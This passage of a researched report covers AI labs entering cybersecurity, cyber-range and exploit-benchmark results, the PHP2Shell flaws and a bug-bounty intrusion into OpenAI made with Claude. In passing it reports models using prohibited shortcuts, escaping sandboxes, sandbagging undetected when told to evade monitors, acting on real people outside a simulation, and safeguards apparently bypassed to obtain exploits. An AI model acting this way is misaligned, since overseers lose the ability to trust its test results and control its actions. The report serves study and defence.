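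The labs could still take over this work by writing their own sensors or buying a company that has them, and their coding agents already run on many developers' machines. Menlo Ventures' *Agents for Security* argues that established firms adapt slowly because they built older products around fixed rules and human investigators, and because they charge for each user or device. If one agent can do the work of ten analysts, a supplier that charges per analyst loses money by selling the agent. This is a reasonable concern, although Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic.

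### Customers, partners and rivals

Ramp's *The cybersecurity moment, and the monetization era* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first companies to get Mythos Preview in April. Both also belong to OpenAI's partner programme. They use the labs' models, help the labs reach buyers and sell products that compete with the labs' own.

Suppose the wholesaler pays its entire $100,000 security budget to a firm like CrowdStrike, which spends $10,000 of it on a lab's model. If the wholesaler then moves $30,000 to the lab's own code scanner, the security firm's sales fall by $30,000. Assuming the firm cuts its spending on the model in proportion, to $7,000, the lab's revenue rises from $10,000 to $37,000. The lab gains from competing with its partner, but if it competes too aggressively, the partner can move the remaining $7,000 to another lab.

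Palo Alto is preparing to become more independent. In November, it agreed to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, a start-up that adapts open-weight models for businesses. Arora said Palo Alto had evaluated nine providers after setting out to train its own models. He wants to "get in the token flow", so that Palo Alto earns money when customers use AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

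Arora also argued that a company needs a second AI model to supervise the agents it uses, and that whoever trains the agent should train the supervisor. A cautious buyer might instead want an independent company to check a lab's agents, especially after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* gives another reason for such checks. Attackers can hide instructions in the code an AI reviewer reads, and many existing defences stop fewer than half of sophisticated attacks of this kind.

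### Start-ups and their supplier

Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at the investment data company PitchBook, told Axios in *Cybersecurity's new race* (2026) that small companies built around AI had a "very unique window" to enter the market before established firms adapted. Investors may pay well for those that succeed. Palo Alto offered about 45 times Applied Compute's revenue because the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue within 18 months of its founding. But Applied Compute trains models for many kinds of business, so its price is a weaker guide to the value of a company that only finds flaws.

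A start-up that builds on a lab's model can lose its business to the lab. Suppose a start-up charges the wholesaler $50,000 a year to scan its code and pays Anthropic $15,000 of that for tokens. Anthropic charges only for tokens when customers use its own scanner, so the wholesaler might get similar scans directly for about $15,000, plus its Claude subscription. The start-up has to persuade the wholesaler that the rest of its service is worth the other $35,000.

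Falling prices help the start-up at first. Between April and November, Anthropic cut the price of its strongest security model by 68%, which would reduce the start-up's token bill from $15,000 to $4,800. But the wholesaler could get the same saving by buying directly from Anthropic, so the start-up may have to pass it on.

Upstarts Media's *These Startups Can Capitalize On AI Security's Coming Boom (And Doom)* gives some idea of what buyers would pay extra for. One buyer cared less about having the best model than about having one she could control. A security chief said that finding 100 vulnerabilities was less valuable than identifying the three urgent ones and leaving the other 97 for later. Identifying the urgent ones at the wholesaler requires knowing that the ordering website brings in most of the company's money and that nobody has used the old supplier portal for two years. A start-up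 that learns such details and works with the wholesaler's staff will be harder to replace than one that only passes code to Claude.

### Taking the market or supplying it

OpenAI and Anthropic have a good chance of taking over code review and much of penetration testing. Their models do the central part of this work, customers can buy them directly from the labs, and some companies already hire fewer consultants. Holmes reported in September, in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, that buyers at big companies had significantly raised planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities. If AI agents become able to run a company's whole defence, the labs could expand from code into monitoring and response, and sensors might become cheap parts that anyone can supply.

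Outside those areas, the evidence up to December better fits the view that the labs will remain mainly suppliers. Security companies' sales grew faster after Mythos, and these companies own the sensors, network positions and customer relationships that a model needs. The market may also grow enough for both sides to do well, so strong results at CrowdStrike don't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic is selling little.

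Better figures could settle much of the question:

| Figure | If the labs take the market | If they mainly supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending once free credits end | They keep buying directly from the labs | They stop, or buy through a security firm |
| The labs' security revenue | Mostly direct sales | Mostly payments from security firms |
| What direct customers buy | Monitoring and response as well as code scanning | Mainly code scanning and testing |
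| Renewals at security firms | More customers leave or spend less | Customers stay and add products |

Security firms' profit margins are also worth watching. If the firms' sales grow but they pay a rising share of that revenue to OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs could capture much of the market's profit without replacing the firms. Palo Alto's purchase of Applied Compute would make this less likely, because Palo Alto would have a cheaper alternative to the labs.

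Renewal rates are slow to show that customers are leaving. If customers sign three-year contracts at a steady rate, only about 22% of contracts would have come up for renewal in the eight months after share prices fell in February. Even if one in ten of those customers had left for an AI lab, the security company would have lost only about 2% of its customers, and new sales could easily have hidden the loss. Competition should show up sooner in the results of companies that sell code scanners on short contracts than in CrowdStrike's.

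## Tests of how well AI models can hack

How much security work OpenAI and Anthropic can take over depends on how well their models find and exploit flaws. Controlled tests are the best evidence of this ability, because testers know what each model had to do and whether it succeeded. In results published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they finished. The network was well protected, but no security staff were defending it.

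### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. To test a model on the food wholesaler's invoice flaw, a researcher could build a small website with the same flaw and hide a secret code in an invoice that the model shouldn't be able to open. The model passes if it reports the code. These puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, but their format reveals that there is something to find, which a real attacker often doesn't know.

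Other tests start from a real flaw that someone has already reported. The model gets the software, usually with a description of the flaw, and has to write a working exploit. Criminals do much the same when they study a patch and attack companies that haven't installed it. The weakness of this design is that the model's training data may include information about the flaw, or even a finished exploit.

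A harder type of test gives the model current software and a goal, such as reading another user's data, without telling it where to look. Success is convincing evidence of skill because the model had no published answer to remember, but a failure may only mean that the software has no flaw that would make the goal possible.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can carry out a whole break-in, like the one at the wholesaler. Failing at one step may end the attack, so a range tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill.

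### Simulated company networks

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI consulted the NCSC on the design. The network went through a security review, and its builders left no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the range and that AISI expected it to hold out for some time.

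GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) put the median cost of a run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

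Luck cannot explain the difference between succeeding in all twelve attempts and never succeeding. But twelve successes don't prove that the model would always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12).

This result is more important than earlier ones because the test had no planted route for the models to find, as a puzzle does. The Astra models found paths that AISI's experts had not intended. AISI described some of the models' work as novel and experimental, and said the models tested their own hypotheses and wrote their own tools.

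Zero Energy was still easier to hack than a real company in some ways, because it was smaller than a typical corporate network and had no security team on duty. A configuration error early in the tests also let the models reach internal resources that AISI had meant to keep off limits, although neither model obtained login credentials. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that an ordinary ChatGPT customer could not expect the same results, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

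AISI's earlier ranges had weaker defences. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* noted that both ranges start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network.

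| Results published | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
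| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI took the better results in May as evidence that a model can improve noticeably between public releases. The rise from three successes to six could be partly chance, because there were only ten attempts each time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because no model had completed it before.

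The number of tokens a model is allowed to use also affects its score. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two earlier ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in tokens raised the number of steps completed by roughly the same amount. The researchers saw no sign of this levelling off, so an attacker with more money than the testers might get further than the published scores suggest.

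In April, AISI let the strongest models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic then listed Mythos Preview input at $25 per million tokens, so an attempt using all 100 million would have cost at least $2,500 before discounts. Three in ten attempts succeeded, which would put the cost at about $8,300 per successful attack. A human tester charging an assumed $150 an hour would cost $3,000 for 20 hours. On these rough figures, the model was more expensive than an expert in April, but by December a different model was successfully attacking a harder network for a few hundred dollars.

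### Writing exploits for known flaws

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more technical tests. A system card is a lab's report on a new model's abilities and safeguards. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and the patch. It has five attempts at each flaw and earns partial credit for progress towards running its own code on the machine.

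GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. In May, Mythos Preview had written full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws and the next-best model for two, according to jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Anthropic post.

OpenAI warned that Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated its perfect score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered and used a different published flaw that was also present in the old software. That would be enough for a criminal attacking an outdated browser, but it doesn't show that Astra could exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

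To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the period Astra's training covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the technology company noze, puts Astra's score on this version at 39%.

The fall from 100% to 39% may exaggerate how much Astra relied on memory, because the two figures may have been scored differently. ExploitBench gives full credit if any of the five attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 40% of them would score about 92% under this rule (1 − 0.6^5), but 40% if the score were the share of attempts that succeeded.

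ExploitGym is stricter in that it gives no credit for partial progress. It contains 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. To succeed, the model must run code on the target, retrieve a hidden code and use the intended flaw. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

In May, Mythos Preview solved 157 challenges, or about 17%, in an earlier version of the test that covered 898 flaws. Opus 4.6 solved 15. Both models had two hours per challenge. OpenAI limited Astra's tokens instead of its time and kept it offline, so the different rules may explain part of the gap between Mythos Preview's 17% and Astra's 42%.

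Mythos Preview retrieved 226 hidden codes, but 69 didn't count because it hadn't used the intended flaw to get them. The remaining 157 are a better measure of skill at the set task, but the full 226 is closer to what a company should worry about, since an intruder can use any flaw that works.

OpenAI said in August that exploiting the V8 flaws in ExploitBench was harder than the tasks in ExploitGym, because V8 has more defenses. Yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The five attempts, partial credit and remembered flaws probably explain much of why it did better on the test OpenAI called harder. Buyers who compare models by a single percentage could easily misjudge them.

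The system card also reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what finished programs do without their source code. The test uses 262 files built from 19 privately written programs. Given four attempts, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the challenges, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used about a quarter as many tokens. If that skill carries over to large commercial products, keeping source code secret will protect companies less than it used to.

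### Looking for unknown flaws

In OpenAI's most demanding test, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Up to 64 copies of the model could work at once, with web access. OpenAI's experts supervised the work for safety but could not give the model ideas or steer it away from dead ends.

Astra first broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. Although the browser work took 41 hours, 64 copies running for that long would total more than 2,600 hours.

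In another OpenAI test, Astra tried to attack 22 software components resembling ones the company uses. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra succeeded on four of the five targets that run other programs but only five of the fourteen that read files, so its overall success rate depends heavily on which components OpenAI chose.

Irregular worked with OpenAI on an outside evaluation that used real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in its FrontierCyber tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be.

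| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium, so human judgements of difficulty don't reliably predict what a model can do. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, but there were only seven, too few to tell us much about how the next model will do.

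Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its normal protections. OpenAI's experts said Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system. The two teams tested different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular kept its tests off the internet, while OpenAI gave the model web access and many copies of itself. Both findings could be true if Astra can break some strong defences with enough time and computing power, but cannot do so reliably.

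This disagreement matters because OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model gets this rating if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. One browser and one operating system are too few to meet the first condition. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second, and it comes from a government body that doesn't sell AI models. OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

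The best model for attack can be weaker than others at defensive work. OpenAI also tests how well models find flaws in a code repository and write useful reports about them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to accept advanced hacking requests, scored lower on this test than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thought this was because the cyber model wrote shorter, less detailed reports. The wholesaler's developers need enough detail to repair the invoice page, so they might prefer Sol's reports.

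### Which company's models are better

AISI has not yet published results for Anthropic's models on Zero Energy, the hardest range, so we cannot tell which company leads on it. Anthropic said in its September system card that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. It also said the model did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

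Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It said the new model was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape from sandboxes, the isolated environments in which testers run it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Anthropic was comparing its own models, so these claims don't help a buyer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

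OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models had close scores on short puzzles in spring. AISI gave models 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

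Sceptics cited similar scores as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. Two models can score about the same on a test that is too easy for both, even if one is much better at difficult exploits. Anthropic said that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure the model properly. It then worked with the academic researchers who built ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Those tests are useful, but they are not wholly independent of the company.

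### How quickly models are taking on longer tasks

Researchers compare models by estimating the length of task each can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. They time people on a range of tasks, or estimate the times, and then find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50%.

A simple version of the calculation is p = 1 / (1 + t/h), where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours, the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A task that takes a person eight hours might take the model only minutes, or the model might never finish it.

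AISI first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. That change raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. By May, the newest models had exceeded the faster trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024, according to Help Net Security.

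Two research groups found similar rates, so it is less likely that one unusual set of tasks produced the trend. But the measure becomes less reliable as models improve, because few tests would take an expert weeks, and timing people on them is expensive. If a model completes every task, its limit is unknown. Extending the trend to a month-long attack therefore involves more guesswork than measuring progress from one hour to two.

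### Help for beginners and agents working alone

AISI's range tests show what a model can do without human help. A government worried about inexperienced criminals also needs to know how much a model helps a person, which requires a different experiment.

Researchers could randomly divide 200 computing students into two equal groups and ask everyone to break into the same practice network, one group with an AI model and the other with only ordinary tools and the web. If 30 students with the model succeeded and 10 without it did, the model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. AISI's estimate of 20 human hours for The Last Ones indicates how difficult it is, but cannot replace this kind of comparison.

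An agent's score can be higher or lower than the success rate of beginners who use it. If a model succeeds alone 60% of the time, beginners using it may succeed less often because they interrupt it, give it poor instructions or fail to set up the tools. A weaker agent may help more than its score suggests if a person can correct the one step it gets wrong. Experts may gain little in success rate but finish in a tenth of the time, and researchers would miss this unless they recorded hours as well as successes.

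OpenAI's expert-led tests were designed to measure the agent alone, so the experts could not contribute ideas. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber also tested models rather than groups of people. None of these tests can show how much Astra would help a student or an experienced criminal.

As agents improve, however, their own scores become a better guide to the danger from beginners, because a model that needs only a general goal leaves less for its user to do. The beginner would still have to get a model without safeguards, choose a victim and collect the ransom without getting caught, and none of the range tests covers those steps.

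### How far open-weight models trail

Criminals can run open-weight models without permission, so those models' scores on these tests may matter more than the scores of stronger restricted models. The Zero Energy results include only OpenAI models, and Irregular's report compares Astra with one other OpenAI model. Neither test measures the gap between restricted and open-weight models.

In its May post, Anthropic predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or roughly between late November 2026 and late May 2027. In April, Edward Wu of Dropzone AI had expected it to take 12 to 18 months. Both companies sell security products, and a short wait for such models would give customers a reason to buy soon.

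"Widely available" is also ambiguous. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, but with safeguards. For attackers, the more important date is when they can download a similarly skilled model and remove its restrictions.

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months gives some idea of what a gap in months would mean. If the leading model can complete tasks that take an expert 20 hours, an open-weight model six months behind could handle tasks of about eight hours, and one 12 months behind could handle tasks of about three and a half. That could still be enough to attack a small company with an old website and few defences.

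Testers could directly measure how far open-weight models lag behind Mythos Preview by running each new one on The Last Ones with the same 100-million-token budget. If the first to match Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts did so in December, the lag would be about eight months. Testers should also run the models on a new range, because published accounts of The Last Ones may have entered the newer models' training data.

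Testing models with their safeguards switched off is a fair way to compare their skill, but it overstates the danger from restricted models, because the labs screen requests and train the models to refuse prohibited ones. In tests with prompts designed to get past those refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. A downloaded model has no outside screening of requests, so a less skilled open-weight model could help a criminal more than Astra with its safeguards on.

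### What the tests leave out

Most importantly, the tests leave out live defenders. In a separate set of short tests, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. But it scored 52% at avoiding detection, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's large advance over Sol may therefore not help it much against a company that watches its network.

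A 32-step attack like The Last Ones would give watchful staff many chances to notice the intruder. But many small companies have nobody watching at night, so an undefended range is more realistic for them.

A test agent also loses nothing when it fails. AISI can reset the network and start again, while a failed attack on the wholesaler could reveal the group's methods and prompt staff to change every password. The risk of exposure matters most to a spy who wants one particular victim. A ransomware gang with thousands of possible victims can accept a low success rate, because a method that works against 3% of 1,000 companies still gives it 30 victims.

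Real networks contain old equipment, undocumented changes and private programs that no model was trained on. The wholesaler's 15-year-old stock system might be harder to attack for an agent trained mostly on well-known software, or it might be easier because it has flaws that a modern practice network lacks. Tests with new flaws and private programs reduce this problem, but a high score on V8 is weak evidence of how well a model could hack a stock system.

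AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined sometimes used prohibited shortcuts in cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Counting these shortcuts as successes can overstate a model's skill at the intended task. But excluding them from the results can hide a real danger, since agents in an AISI exercise in July acted on real people and organisations outside the simulation.

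A low score can also understate a model's ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. The experiment showed that Astra could do this when instructed, not that it had held back in its cyber tests. But a model could behave differently when it recognises a test than when it believes it is attacking a real company, and testers would find this hard to detect from the score alone. A failed attempt is therefore weaker evidence about a model's ability than a successful exploit, which proves the model can do at least that much.

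## What happened when AI searched real software for flaws

In 2026, AI models found flaws in real software much faster than people could confirm them, write patches and get users to install the patches. Tests don't include these later steps, because a test ends when the model finds the flaw.

Anthropic's researchers began the year by searching open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many other programs reuse. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had found at least 500 serious flaws, and by autumn Anthropic's models had flagged tens of thousands of possible ones.

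### Glasswing's results

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its search for flaws in open-source software, which it runs alongside Project Glasswing. The table gives the totals as of 2 November, except the severity figure, which comes from Anthropic's May update.

| Count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, most of it unchecked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Flaws that outside security firms judged real, out of 6,376 they reviewed |
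| Confirmed as serious (May) | 1,094 | Flaws that reviewers rated high or critical, out of 1,752 they assessed |
| Reported | 5,087 | Reports that the maintainers of 680 projects have received |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers have fixed, as far as Anthropic knows |

The confirmed flaws and the reported flaws mostly don't overlap. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. The other 1,862 reports went through the outside firms, so more than 4,100 confirmed flaws had not reached maintainers that way. Other people had already reported some of these flaws. Anthropic says that it and its reviewers lacked the capacity to report many others.

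"Confirmed" flaws include real ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to appear.

By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its finds as high or critical severity. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the flaws would prove serious, based on the share that reviewers had confirmed. This projection assumes that the unreviewed finds resemble the reviewed ones. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives a total of more than 10,000 serious flaws in Glasswing's first month. That total probably includes flaws in members' private software, which outsiders cannot check.

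The flaws Anthropic has publicly described vary widely in severity. One in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Others are low-rated memory errors that few attackers would bother with.

Reviewers are falling further behind. Between early October and 2 November, the models flagged roughly 9,000 more possible flaws, while the reviewers checked about 400.

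In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found something "fishy" in data that Anthropic asked readers to take on trust. Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses the trust problem by listing 7,349 findings as cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from the details of each flaw. When Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint, which would expose any rewriting. Outsiders cannot judge a finding until Anthropic publishes its details. The dashboard cannot settle the dispute over Mythos because it covers only Anthropic's own models.

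### The two PHP flaws

PHP is an open-source programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two vulnerabilities, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either one to run code on a web server without logging in. If the food wholesaler's ordering website uses PHP, a criminal might have been able to break in even if the wholesaler's own code had no mistakes.

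One flaw occurs when a web request reaches its memory limit at the wrong moment, leaving half-finished data that PHP later treats as complete. The other occurs when a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request. Nearly every request passes through the affected parts of PHP, so the flaws were dangerous and a careless fix could break many websites.

A developer first noticed signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The developer was fixing a finding from the security firm Quarkslab's audit of PHP. The security team thought attackers might be able to exploit the problem but found no way to do so. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing the makers of many add-ons to change their code. The team needed consensus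 but could not agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure", and the team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

AI-assisted audits ended the argument in August 2026. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to use the old problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August, as did OpenAI on 18 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the researchers used models from OpenAI and Google.

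OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates support this, since the earliest known attack attempt came in October. But the claim understates the role of the developer who noticed the problem in 2024. The audits mainly added proof that it was dangerous, after which the foundation's security staff made it their top priority. It is also unclear how much of the work the models did alone, because Calif credited another researcher with the initial discovery and with developing an exploit.

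PHP's developers had scanned the language with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the memory problem became urgent only after the August reports. Companies should be wary of treating one scan, even by a leading model, as proof that code is safe.

### The leak and the emergency release

The repair took ten weeks, and people eventually had to work through weekends and around the clock. The foundation planned to publish the patches on 22 October and gave them to software distributors in advance so their customers could update at once.

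The plan failed two days early, when the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept spreading after it deleted the original. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the foundation blamed the video for speeding up other people's work on exploits. The foundation examined several of their attempts that evening and found none that worked.

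The foundation moved the release forward by a day. Early on 21 October, before the official release, the security company Chainguard published software packages that contained the fix. Anyone could then compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaws, while most users still had no patch. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

The official patches appeared at 14:00 UTC. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Some administrators tried changing PHP's settings as a stopgap, but Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP developer, told them that the only real protection was to upgrade (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

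Many operators of PHP systems could not easily patch them. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, used old versions that the PHP project no longer fixes. Cisco's threat researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Operating-system suppliers sometimes adapt fixes for old versions, so some systems running unsupported versions may still be protected.

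### What attackers did with the flaws

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, on one of the decoy systems it runs to attract attackers. That was four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*) and three days before the leak became public. Someone had probably either learned of the flaws early or found them independently.

After the release, attacks became common but rarely succeeded. By the morning of 26 October, a research lab in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on unpatched decoys, which Karimi had deliberately made easy to exploit. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to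 an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in.

CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, then confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. On 27 October, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the extent of the damage remained unclear and that the mass attacks people feared had apparently not happened.

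The most serious known case became public two days later. The security firm Dream said that an attacker had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to compromise 24 firewalls, devices that filter the traffic entering a network. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the attacker narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 in four countries. On 22 of the compromised firewalls, the attacker only left a way to get back in. The other two belonged to an organisation with links to the US government, where the attacker obtained passwords, private keys and a map of the network. Another firm, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws.

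Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese actor, partly because of the language and tools it found. It also found signs that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. These signs don't show which parts of the attack AI carried out. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report.

In early December, Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins could mean that it had, or that fast patching and temporary closures had worked. The flaws may also have been hard to use, because an attacker generally had to adapt the exploit to each kind of server. Trail of Bits reportedly had an exploit that worked on normal configurations but kept it private, so this difficulty might not have protected unpatched sites for long. On 21 October, administrators knew that a demonstration had leaked and that attacks had begun, so closing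 a website for a few hours was a reasonable precaution for most of them.

On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the original fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. A site that updated promptly in October but didn't install the later patches was vulnerable again within weeks.

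### The research break-in at OpenAI

In mid-September, three researchers at the security company Hacktron described how they had used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's internal systems. They were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI, which pays outsiders who find them.

*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) summarises the researchers' account. They combined a flaw in another supplier's software with one in OpenAI's own systems. Less than 72 hours after they began investigating the first flaw, they had access to an internal OpenAI code repository through an employee's account. They said they avoided looking at sensitive information. To prove they had got in, they proposed a harmless change to the code.

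OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and later paid the researchers $6,500. The flaw in the supplier's software also affected dozens of other major online services, which OpenAI's fix did not protect.

Claude Opus 4.8 found the supplier's flaw but could not write a reliable exploit. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the researchers used it to build one overnight. This fits the test results, where newer models were sharply better at writing exploits, although one team's project is not a controlled comparison. The public version of Opus 5 was supposed to refuse to write exploits, so either Hacktron had approved access or the safeguards did not stop the researchers.

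Skilled people still chose the target and directed the work. The case therefore shows that AI can help experts break into a well-funded technology company within days, but not that a beginner could do the same.

### The hours behind each real flaw

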